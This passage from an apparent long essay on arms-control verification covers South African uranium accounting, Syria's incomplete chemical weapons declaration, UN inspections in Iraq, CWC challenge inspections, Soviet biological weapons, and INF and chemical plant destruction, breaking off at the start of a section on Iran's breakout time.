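By the time of the announcement, the IAEA had been trying for more than a year to establish how much highly enriched uranium the Y Plant had made before it closed in February 1990. To check the plant's output, inspectors had to balance the U-235 fed into it against the U-235 in the enriched product, the depleted uranium and the gas lost along the way.

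The depleted uranium was the main difficulty. Because it had little value, the operators had stored it in more than 270 cylinders without mixing the contents evenly or measuring them precisely. Stumpf notes that the cylinders contained far more U-235 than the highly enriched uranium did, so a small measurement error could hide a large amount of bomb material.

Suppose such a plant had received 150 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains about 1,070 kilograms of U-235, and the cylinders held about 690 kilograms of it. The product should then contain about 380 kilograms. If the cylinders actually held 10 percent less, the plant could have made bomb material containing another 69 kilograms of U-235, or nearly three significant quantities, without leaving a gap in its accounts.

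In September 1992, the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete, but that the accounts of the Y Plant and of a larger enrichment plant both showed discrepancies. Inspectors then made four more visits to review the records of each period when the Y Plant ran or stood idle, and asked its staff to explain them. One long stoppage began in August 1979, when the uranium gas reacted with the hydrogen that carried it, and the plant produced no more highly enriched uranium until July 1981. Technical reports from the time described how the process lost uranium in chemical reactions. These explanations reduced the discrepancy until the IAEA judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the accounts balanced.

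The inspectors also used thousands of operating records to calculate how much highly enriched uranium the Y Plant could have produced, and the result was consistent with the declared amount. This was a useful second test because a state that had hidden part of the output would have had to falsify the operating records as well as the uranium accounts. Both tests relied on South African records, though the IAEA examined some of the originals.

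Third, inspectors traced the uranium through the weapons programme. Records from both the Atomic Energy Corporation and Armscor showed that all the highly enriched uranium sent to the bomb factory had come back. For the other parts of the bombs, inspectors compared construction log books with handwritten dismantling lists, and matched the identification numbers on the surviving pieces.

This evidence had gaps. Officials had regarded natural and depleted uranium as ordinary metal and had not recorded what was sent to the weapons programme. Nobody had recorded the dismantling of the first bomb either. The IAEA left the discrepancy at the larger enrichment plant for later, because that plant was designed to make only low-enriched uranium. South Africa had also ruled out questions about its foreign suppliers and about the military systems that might have delivered the bombs. Kelley considers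 these limits reasonable and says they did not prevent a conclusion.

The IAEA reported in September 1993 that its findings were consistent with the declared programme and that it had no information suggesting undeclared facilities. Stumpf complained that South Africa had faced a lot of unnecessary pressure during the investigation, which might have derailed the process in other circumstances. The IAEA's work continued, and in 2010 it first drew its "broader conclusion" that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for.

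The investigation would be hard to repeat now. Kelley's first lesson for future inspections is that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors can analyse it thoroughly. But weapon drawings are dangerous to keep, and the IAEA team itself advised South Africa to destroy its remaining archive after three months. In the late 1990s the agency lost its own daily files on the South African visits, and staff shredded some of them when they turned up in 2008.

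### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, 27 production facilities and 26 locations in all. Ships took the declared chemicals out of the country in 2014, and other states destroyed them. The OPCW verified the destruction of every declared production facility.

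Everything Syria declared was therefore eliminated, but its declaration was incomplete. From 2014, a special OPCW team questioned Syria about the gaps and inconsistencies. According to the OPCW's monthly report *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the team raised 26 issues, of which seven had been settled by May 2026. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions.

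Chemical attacks also continued. *Assad's chemical legacy*, an analysis on the Polish defence news site Defence24, notes that the OPCW found that government forces had used sarin and chlorine, and that Islamic State had used mustard gas. In July 2020, the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used in three attacks in March 2017. Syria did not comply, and in 2021 the OPCW's members suspended some of its rights as a member.

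Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the OPCW investigate further. The OPCW had information on more than 100 additional locations that might have been part of the programme. By May 2026, its teams had visited more than 20 locations, collected 19 samples and interviewed former chemical weapons experts several times. Samples from rusting, buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. The authorities also handed over boxes of documents, including three that held more than 7,500 pages.

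In May 2026, inspectors visited undeclared sites in central and northern Syria and found dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals and equipment. UN Geneva (2026) reported that some of the rockets were the same type as those used at Ghouta in 2013. The OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, said the finds confirmed that Assad's government had withheld information and tried to mislead inspectors, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*.

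The new government amended the declaration in June, adding a production facility, two storage facilities, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. OPCW members restored Syria's rights in July. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. The bombs were unfilled, so destroying them removed a means of delivering chemical agents but not any of the agents themselves. On 26 November, Syria's state news agency reported the destruction of a first chemical missile (Shatta (2026), *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*). The OPCW chief's speech two days earlier mentioned only the bombs, according to another of the agency's reports (Ibrahim (2026), *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

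Russia, Assad's former ally, still disputes the OPCW's case. In September 2026, its UN ambassador accused the OPCW's staff of dragging out the process for more than a decade to blame the former government, The National reported. The new Syrian government has an interest in exposing Assad, but OPCW inspectors saw the munitions themselves, and their doubts about the declaration date from 2014, when Assad was in power.

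### Telling the two states apart

Some of the more visible signs of a state's honesty were misleading. South Africa concealed its bombs for about 20 months after joining the NPT and shredded documents just before admitting to them. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks of the Ghouta attack and gave up a large stockpile within a year. A government that saw only these events might well have trusted Syria more than South Africa.

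The discrepancies were a better guide to whether a declaration was complete. In South Africa, the main discrepancy shrank as inspectors saw more records, because the staff's explanations fitted other evidence that the inspectors could check. In Syria, inspectors had settled only seven of 26 issues after more than a decade. The chemical attacks there were stronger evidence still. An army cannot buy sarin for another purpose, so its use after 2014 meant that Syria had either kept some or made more. Chlorine is weaker evidence of a hidden stock because it is an ordinary industrial chemical.

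South Africa admitted inspectors to every facility they asked for, including unlisted ones that only the inspectors had identified. The OPCW did not get comparable access in Syria until Assad fell, so its failure to find hidden munitions before then was poor evidence that none existed.

Syria's declaration would have been harder to check than South Africa's even if it had been honest, partly because of the materials involved. All of South Africa's bomb uranium began as natural uranium, with a known share of U-235, so inspectors could compare what went into the enrichment plant with what came out. Chemical weapons start from many compounds, some with ordinary industrial uses, and an account of chemicals does not include empty bombs.

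*Lessons from Past Nuclear Disarmament* (2018), a study by the American weapons laboratory Sandia, compared five countries and found that the inspected state's cooperation was the most important factor in successful verification. Without Syria's cooperation, outsiders could establish that its declaration was wrong, but not what was missing from it. Finding that out took access to buried barrels, military archives and the people who had worked in the programme. Likewise, only the operators of South Africa's Y Plant could explain why uranium seemed to be missing from the plant's accounts.

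But a cooperative government can only share what it knows. South Africa's officials had run the programme they were explaining, while Syria's new rulers inherited theirs from Assad's government, which they had fought. By October 2026 they had given the OPCW more than 100,000 documents, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. But their foreign minister said that the old government had hidden or destroyed other records, and that land mines and damaged sites were slowing the work. They have also lost evidence themselves. Early in 2026 they opened an investigation into the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from a site near Aleppo that they had already reported to the OPCW.

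## Inspecting a state that resists

On 19 January 2017, the OPCW told Syria that inspectors would visit Barzah, a research centre near Damascus, in ten days. Two days before the team was due to leave, Syria asked for a postponement on security grounds, and it did not let the inspectors in until 25 February. Even then, they did not see the whole site. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, points out that the delay may have given Assad's government time to move any chlorine it kept there.

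A government can obstruct inspectors without refusing them. Negotiators therefore try to settle beforehand who will inspect, where they may go, how much warning the state gets and whose intelligence the inspectors may use.

### Who inspects

Rival states can inspect each other, set up a new body to do it, or use an existing body's inspectors. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) compares these arrangements using Uppsala University's data on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties did the inspecting 95 percent of the time and an institution's inspectors did it 4.9 percent of the time. In treaties among many states, the share for an institution's inspectors was 47.4 percent.

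The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, which makes more than 18,000 pairs of states. That is far too many for each pair to arrange its own visits, so a shared institution is more practical. An accused government also finds it harder to dismiss an institution's findings as a rival's propaganda.

A rival state has more reason to look hard than an institution does, and it has its own satellites and spies. All ten treaty clauses in the data that protect this kind of surveillance from interference are in two-party treaties. Institutions use remote monitoring, such as on-site cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. This equipment reduces the need for visits, but only while the host leaves it alone. North Korea, for example, cut the IAEA's seals in 2002.

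In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 in the same Uppsala database. They found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight at all, and therefore no inspectors. Their heading applies this figure to "regulated weapons", but they counted agreements, and several agreements can cover one weapon. They also found that states concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

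Agreements on more dangerous weapons tend to have only somewhat stronger verification. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as inspectors' access and whether inspections start automatically. High-risk agreements averaged about 14 points more than low-risk ones. The first START treaty scored highest, at 58.69, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82.

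Wan, Miars and colleagues attribute the high scores to political symmetry, since each superpower could demand from the other what it had to accept itself. Symmetry doesn't explain the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which scored 48.82 although only Iran opened its sites. The scores also depend on weights the researchers chose, and they measure what the agreements' texts allow rather than what inspectors did. All three Uppsala studies came out of a two-day research event.

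### How many sites to visit

Inspectors can seldom visit every site, so they often choose at random. Suppose a state has listed 100 sites and is hiding violations at 5 of them. If inspectors never visit the same site twice, the chance that *n* visits miss all five is

(100 − n)(99 − n)(98 − n)(97 − n)(96 − n) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96)

With 36 visits this comes to 10.1 percent, and with 37 it falls to 9.3 percent. Inspectors therefore need 37 visits for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one violation. The number changes a great deal with the circumstances:

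| Circumstances | Visits needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|
| 5 of 100 sites hide violations | 37 |
| 10 of 100 sites hide violations | 20 |
| 1 of 100 sites hides a violation | 90 |
| 5 of 1,000 sites hide violations | 369 |
| 5 of 100, but a visit to a guilty site finds the violation only half the time | 74 |
| 5 of 100, and a reliable tip places all five among 20 of the sites | 7 |

A state that needs only one hidden workshop is much more likely to escape detection than one that needs a whole industry. The last two rows show the effects of advance notice and intelligence. If a long warning lets the state clear away half the evidence, inspectors need twice as many visits. A good tip cuts the number by four-fifths.

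The arithmetic also assumes that the sites where violations occur are on the list. To find a site that the state has left out, inspectors need the right to visit unlisted places and some idea of where to look.

### What UN inspectors found in Iraq

The UN inspectors in Iraq had more legal power than any before them. UNSCOM, a new body, could name sites that Iraq had not declared, and the IAEA, which handled the nuclear work, could inspect the sites UNSCOM named. But both bodies had no spies or satellites of their own and depended on governments, especially the American government, for intelligence.

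Resolution 687 gave Iraq 15 days to declare its weapons. Under the resolution, the ban on Iraqi exports, including oil, would lapse once the UN Security Council agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament. In April 1991, Iraq declared 53 missiles and some of its chemical weapons, and denied having a biological weapons programme.

Iraq began resisting within weeks. In June, Iraqi guards fired warning shots when nuclear inspectors approached lorries carrying uranium enrichment equipment. In September, Iraqi officials held inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors refused to return documents they had found on the design of a nuclear weapon.

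Iraq made its most damaging decision that summer, when it secretly destroyed many undeclared missiles and chemical and biological weapons. In March 1992 it admitted destroying missiles and chemical weapons. It had broken the resolution by doing so without inspectors, and it had kept poor records. UNSCOM spent years trying to confirm what Iraq had destroyed. Its teams dug up missile fragments and eventually accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union. They could not account for anthrax that Iraq said it had poured away.

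The weapons that Iraq handed over were easier to deal with. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of about 38,500 chemical munitions, some of them empty, along with 690 tonnes of chemical agents, more than 3,000 tonnes of their ingredients, and 48 missiles. By most estimates it destroyed far more of Iraq's unconventional weapons than the 1991 bombing had.

Iraq hid its biological programme for four years, until inspectors traced it through imports. Foreign suppliers' records showed that Iraq had bought tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply. Its hospitals could have used only a small part of it. Iraq could not explain the rest, and on 1 July 1995 it admitted having made biological agents but denied putting them into weapons.

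Five weeks later, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan after a family quarrel. Iraq expected him to talk, so it led inspectors to more than half a million pages of documents at a farm and admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin. It also revealed a 1990 crash plan to build one nuclear weapon from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards.

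Inspectors forced Iraq's first admission about its biological programme before Kamel defected, but Iraq admitted making biological weapons after he left. Coe and Vaynman give the inspectors too little credit when they write that outsiders discovered most of the programme only because of his chance defection. In 1996, UNSCOM demolished Al Hakam, an anthrax plant that Iraq had described as an animal feed factory.

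Kamel also told the inspectors that he had ordered the destruction of all the banned weapons in 1991. They could not confirm his claim, and few people outside the UN heard of it until 2003. He went back to Iraq in February 1996 after receiving a pardon, and Saddam's relatives killed him within days.

### The spying charge and the withdrawal

After 1995, UNSCOM searched less for weapons than for the organisation that had hidden them. This search led inspectors to the Special Security Office, which also guarded Saddam, and to his palaces, where a great deal could be hidden because of their size. Iraq accused the inspectors of spying for the United States. In November 1997 it expelled the American inspectors, then let them back a week later after Russia mediated.

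The charge was partly true. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services. UNSCOM was vulnerable to this because governments lent it most of its staff and some of its equipment.

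In February 1998, the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, went to Baghdad and agreed special rules with Iraq for inspecting eight presidential sites, including that diplomats would accompany the inspectors. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait*, a collection of Security Council documents, records that the Council threatened Iraq with the "severest consequences" if it broke the rules. Inspectors visited the sites a few weeks later and found no banned items, but many of the buildings held no documents or computers because Iraq had emptied them during the weeks of negotiation.

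By this time Iraq had little reason to expect the sanctions relief that Resolution 687 offered in return for disarmament. US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright had said in 1997 that sanctions should not end merely because Iraq gave up its weapons. On 31 October 1998, President Clinton signed a law that made Saddam's removal American policy. The same day, Iraq ended all cooperation with UNSCOM, which it had been reducing since August.

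Iraq relented in November under threat of air strikes. On 15 December, UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. He withdrew his staff the next day, on American advice, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Iraq did not let inspectors return for nearly four years, except for IAEA staff who made routine checks on declared uranium.

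### The return and what came after

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, under Hans Blix. Its inspectors were UN employees, which was meant to answer the spying charge. Iraq still refused them. According to The Independent's report on the findings of the later American investigation, Saddam did not grasp until January 2002 how much the attacks of 11 September 2001 had changed his position. By the time he agreed to admit inspectors, with American forces gathering around Iraq, it was "far too late".

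The Council unanimously passed Resolution 1441 in November 2002, giving Iraq a "final opportunity". Inspectors began work on 27 November and made more than 700 inspections in less than four months, usually without notice and sometimes at palaces. They found a few empty chemical warheads and a missile whose range slightly exceeded the 150-kilometre limit, and Iraq began destroying those missiles under their supervision. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Blix asked for a few more months, but the United States and Britain invaded on 20 March.

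The Iraq Survey Group, a largely American team, then searched the country. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, the team had unlimited access, and by October 2003 its first head, David Kay, had found remnants of programmes but no weapons. His successor, Charles Duelfer, a former UNSCOM official, published the full report in September 2004. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991 and suspended its programmes by 1996. Soldiers did find chemical shells from before 1991, many of them leaking.

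The inspections and Iraq's secret destruction of weapons in 1991 had together disarmed the country, but nobody outside could be sure of it. American intelligence agencies knew Iraq was skilled at hiding things, so after 1998 they took the lack of evidence for weapons as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well.

### Why Iraq obstructed inspectors it had little to hide from

Coe and Vaynman use the transparency–security trade-off to explain Iraq's conduct. Saddam faced US-backed coup plots, and inspectors who learned how his guards worked could have helped the plotters. Their best evidence is that almost every visit Iraq blocked was to a palace or a site connected with the Special Security Office. In captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials also discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

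The rival explanation is that Saddam wanted his enemies, especially Iran, to think he might still have the weapons. The blog post *What the Duelfer report actually says* quotes the report's finding that he needed "to portray a strong military capability to deter internal and external threats". Coe and Vaynman reject this view.

Iraq's conduct does not fit well with the theory that Saddam was mainly bluffing, that is, pretending to have banned weapons. Iraq said for years that it had none, and in December 2002 it gave the UN some 12,000 pages saying so. Bluffing also does not explain why it let inspectors into many factories and military sites but stopped them at the offices of his bodyguards.

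Saddam's own account could support either explanation. In 2004, as a prisoner, he told an FBI interviewer that he had feared Iran more than the American response to his refusal of inspectors. His reason was a fear of exposure, since inspections would have shown the Iranians where they could do Iraq the most damage. But he was talking to his captors, and he may have preferred to name Iran rather than admit that he feared his own people.

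The evidence favours exposure as Iraq's motive after 1995. Before then, Iraq had a simpler motive, because it was hiding a biological programme. Coe and Vaynman go too far in arguing that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted any inspection. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of Duelfer's report, Saddam wanted to end the sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons afterwards. A ruler with that plan has reason to keep inspectors away from his scientists and papers even if he has no weapons left.

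### The challenge inspection

Iraq accepted inspectors after losing a war. The Chemical Weapons Convention is meant to give inspectors similar access to any site in a state that has not been defeated. In a challenge inspection, one member accuses another of violating the convention, and OPCW inspectors who are nationals of neither state go to the site the accuser names.

The accused state gets 12 hours' notice before the team lands, but it can take much longer to open the doors. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets these limits, counted from the team's arrival at the airport or other point of entry:

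- Within 12 hours, the state must start recording the vehicles that leave the site.
- Within 24 hours, it must accept the perimeter that the accuser requested or propose another.
- Within 36 hours, it must bring the team to the perimeter. If the two sides still disagree about where the line should run, they have 72 more hours to settle it.
- Within 108 hours, it must give the team access inside.

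The inspectors then have 84 hours on site, unless the state agrees to more. A state that uses every delay has five days between the first warning and inspectors entering a building. Greengarden expects that Syria would have used the talks to propose a much narrower perimeter. The rules forbid that, because an alternative perimeter must include all of the requested one. The state might instead propose a larger perimeter, which would give the inspectors more buildings to search in the same time.

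Inspectors can use the delay too. Once they reach the perimeter, they can film the exits, take air and soil samples outside the fence, and ask to look inside departing vehicles. But they may not search people who leave, or their private cars. A state could probably smuggle out documents and small samples, but not a production line.

Once inspectors are inside, "managed access" allows the state to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, switch off computers, and limit sample analysis to showing whether listed chemicals are present. The state may also ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random. If they picked 20 out of 100, and 5 held evidence, they would have a 68 percent chance of entering at least one of the five. The state must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it hides is not connected with the suspected violation.

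Practice runs suggest that this protects secrets fairly well. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports that Britain held trial inspections at its own defence sites and concluded that no building is too sensitive to allow inspectors some form of access. The hosts also learned not to help too much, because it made inspectors suspect that someone was steering them. But those trials used teams of about ten people, and a large chemical complex might need thirty or more.

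### Why nobody has asked for one

No member state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, even though members have accused each other of breaking it. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that states do not use the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected state. That power cannot stop an inspection on its own, because eleven of the Executive Council's 41 members can prevent the Council from blocking a request. Greengarden counts at least twelve Council members that publicly condemned Syria in 2018 and supported air strikes against it.

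The patron matters more once the inspectors have reported and the Council judges their findings. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that a decision of substance needs the votes of two-thirds of all Council members, or 28. An accuser with eleven friendly members can therefore launch an inspection but still fail to get a finding of breach if fourteen members withhold their votes.

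The accuser faces other risks. Its request has to include the information behind its suspicion, which may reveal a spy or an intercepted telephone line. The accused may respond by demanding an inspection of the accuser's own bases. Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find anything as plain as a filled shell and would at best find a pattern of discrepancies. An inspection that found nothing would let a guilty government claim that the OPCW had cleared it.

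States also disagree about whether an accuser must exhaust consultations before it requests an inspection. China, Iran and Russia have held that it must. The European Union replies that the drafters changed "shall make every effort" to "should, whenever possible". The passage on consultations in Article IX, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, also begins by preserving the right to a challenge inspection. The European reading is better, but a suspected state could still use the dispute to portray a request as abusive.

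In April 2018, after a chlorine attack on Douma, near Damascus, the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three Syrian sites, 76 of them at Barzah. Greengarden argues that governments with intelligence good enough to aim missiles could have drawn a perimeter for inspectors. OPCW inspectors had found no listed chemicals at Barzah in November 2017, but they detected one there in November 2018, after the strike. The United Nations' *Syria’s Chemical Weapons Declaration Still Inaccurate, Unfinished* reports that Syria had still not explained it in July 2023.

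But the three governments wanted to punish an attack that had already happened, while a challenge inspection is a way to uncover a hidden programme. They also had other means of investigation, such as the fact-finding mission the OPCW sent to Douma, and OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021 without a challenge inspection. Accusers still seem to prefer such routes. In November 2026 the British government, in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, accused Russia of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine and asked the OPCW to identify those responsible.

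The OPCW may now struggle to mount a large inspection. The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reported that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, mainly because the United States had not paid its dues. Its new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operations would pause in December.

Some governments may have obeyed the convention because a rival could demand an inspection, and that effect would leave no evidence. But every year without a request makes the threat less believable, and diplomats were already worried about this in 2002.

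### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has no procedure for inspecting a member that resists. A member that suspects another of a violation can consult it or complain to the Security Council. The Soviet Union, which committed the largest known violation of the treaty, had a veto on the Council.

The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons work at about the time it joined the ban on such weapons. It set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines and vaccines but developed weapons from diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Together with military laboratories, it employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak but had no right to inspect the site,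 and the dispute lasted more than a decade.

The Soviet biological weapons programme came to light through a defector, as much of Iraq's did. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989 and described it. Britain and the United States confronted the Soviet leadership in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four institutes. They saw equipment poorly suited to making medicines, but their hosts denied any weapons work. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

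Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats but would expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories. Iraq's case lends some support to the first objection, because inspectors there had far wider powers than the protocol offered and still took four years to extract an admission. But they were able to expose Iraq's programme because they had the authority to ask what its growth medium was for, which nobody had in the Soviet Union.

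Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in September 1992 to visit each other's biological sites. The visits stopped after a few years in a dispute over access to military facilities, and Russia has never let foreign inspectors into its military biological laboratories.

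## Dismantling a programme and keeping it ended

Once inspectors know what a programme consists of, the state can destroy its weapons, stocks of material and plants while the inspectors watch. The programme's scientists and engineers keep what they have learned, so a restart remains possible even after termination.

### Destroying missiles

The INF Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whatever warhead they carried. By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001).

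Under the INF Treaty, each side's inspectors first spent 90 days counting missiles at every site the other had declared, 133 of them Soviet and 31 American. The missiles then went to 12 elimination sites. The Federation of American Scientists' official history, *INF Elimination Inspections*, gives the deadlines for destroying them as 18 months for the shorter-range types and three years for the rest.

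The treaty had a separate protocol on how to destroy each type of missile and launcher. The text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems*, sets out these steps:

1. Just before the work starts, an inspector from the other side records the type and number of items, looking inside the launch canisters if necessary.
2. The owner burns or blows up the rocket stages. The inspector first checks that a stage due for burning carries no measuring instruments, which would turn its destruction into a useful test, and then watches until the fire is out.
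3. Crews crush the nose sections, slice cruise missiles lengthwise and cut up the launching gear. They must cut at places that are not assembly joints, so that nobody can bolt the pieces back together.
4. The owner's representative and the leader of the inspectors both sign a record of what they have destroyed.

Each side could also destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them during the first six months, as the Soviet Union did with some of its SS-20s. The owner could not collect flight data from these launches. The broken foundations of demolished launch shelters had to stay visible to satellites for six months or until inspectors had visited.

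Before sending a missile to the elimination site, either country could remove the nuclear warhead and guidance system, its most valuable parts, and keep them for other weapons. Both governments accepted this because the treaty dealt with missiles, and neither wanted the other's inspectors to examine its warheads.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

A state can replace destroyed missiles if the factory that made them is still running. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled SS-20s and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars.

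From July 1988, each country could keep up to 30 inspectors at one plant in the other, day and night, for 13 years. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the Americans at Votkinsk could not enter the plant, but they weighed and measured any railcar large enough to hold a banned missile, and scanned its contents. They could look for differences such as the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. Eight times a year, they could also choose a canister and have it opened.

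Opening eight canisters a year was enough to make cheating risky. If 40 canisters had left in a year and four of them had held SS-20s, eight random openings would have had a 61 percent chance of finding at least one, even if the scanner had missed all four.

The Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where an American company had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. The United States was not making a missile there that looked like the Pershing II, but it offered the site for reciprocity.

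The ban on missiles had no end date, but the inspections stopped on 31 May 2001, after the United States had carried out 851 and the Soviet Union and its successors 540. According to American intelligence, Russia began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* explains how Russia hid the tests. The treaty let states test longer-range missiles from fixed launchers if they meant to base them on ships or aircraft. Russia flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one, and combined the results.

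Russia denied breaking the treaty, but the other members of NATO endorsed the American finding in December 2018, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. In August 2025, Russia announced that it would no longer observe its own moratorium on deploying such missiles (Associated Press, *Russia will no longer abide by self-imposed moratorium on intermediate-range missiles*, 2025).

Longer monitoring at Votkinsk would probably not have prevented this. An American team stayed there after 2001 under the START treaty, as the Arms Control Association noted at the time, but a different organisation, the Novator design bureau, developed the 9M729. The gate inspections provided good evidence about Votkinsk but none about other factories.

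### Destroying chemical stocks

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention destroyed far more material than the missile treaty covered, and took much longer. Eight states together declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, and by July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all of it. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000. One of the eight has asked the OPCW not to name it, according to the OPCW's annual report (2025).

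The convention gave its first members until April 2007 to destroy their chemical weapons. Russia finished in 2017, and the United States in July 2023, more than 16 years late. The OPCW had repeatedly extended the American deadline, most recently to September 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. Russia had started late because it lacked money. In the United States, people living near the last two sites, in Kentucky and Colorado, opposed burning the weapons, so the army had to develop other methods.

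These delays were poor evidence of cheating, because inspectors were present while the destruction plants operated and knew how much remained. A state that wants to keep chemical weapons can more easily leave them out of its declaration, as Syria did. The total of 72,304 tonnes covers only declared weapons. AFP's *US destroys its last chemical weapons* (2023) listed Myanmar, Iran, Russia and Syria as members suspected of having undeclared stocks.

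Some of the work continues. In 2024 inspectors visited the Kentucky site every quarter to check the destruction of contaminated weapon parts. Nineteen states had declared 157,445 old chemical weapons, made before 1946, and had destroyed about 78 percent of them. In China, crews had destroyed 118,620 of the roughly 153,700 chemical weapons that Japanese forces abandoned there.

### Razing or converting a factory

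A stock of nerve agent takes years to destroy, but a working factory could replace it. The convention therefore requires a state to shut its chemical weapons plants almost at once and gives it longer to demolish them. The OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification* sets out the sequence:

1. Within 90 days of joining, the state closes the plant. It bars staff from the production buildings, disconnects the equipment, bolts solid plates across the pipes and cuts off road and rail access for heavy transport.
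2. Between 90 and 120 days after the state joins, inspectors confirm that production has stopped, check the list of buildings and equipment, and attach seals. They can return up to four times a year, usually with 48 hours' notice.
3. At least 180 days before demolition, the state submits a plan that covers every item on the list.
4. The state destroys the buildings and equipment, including standard equipment, while inspectors watch.

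The Chemical Weapons Convention gave members ten years from its entry into force to destroy the plants that made the most dangerous agents, and five years to destroy other plants. It divided the ten years into three periods and required members to reduce their production capacity in each, a process the drafters called "levelling out". This partly solved the problem of who disarms first, over which the American and Soviet plans of 1946 for controlling atomic energy had failed. A state with large plants had to destroy more capacity in each period than a state with small ones, so neither had to disarm completely while the other waited.

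A state can also convert a plant to civilian use if the OPCW's members approve its request. The state must then destroy all specialised equipment and remove any features that distinguish the buildings from ordinary chemical works. The converted plant may not make, process or use the chemicals on the convention's two strictest lists. For ten years after the conversion, inspectors can enter at any time, see every area and take samples. After that, the Executive Council decides what further checks are needed.

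By the end of 2023, the OPCW had certified all 97 plants that 14 states had declared, 74 as destroyed and 23 as converted. The OPCW soon removes its instruments and ends routine checks at a demolished plant, but it continues to inspect a converted one. This seems a fair condition for letting a state keep the jobs and some of the investment, since a converted plant still has trained chemical workers and a site with power and transport.

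### Iran's limits and breakout time

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) was much less ambitious, letting Iran keep its enrichment industry within agreed limits. American officials judged the limits mainly by breakout time, the time a state would need to go from its permitted activities to a prohibited weapon. In practice they counted only the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, not the time needed to build it. They estimated this at two to three months before the deal and at least a year under it.

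| | Before the deal | Under the deal | Duration |
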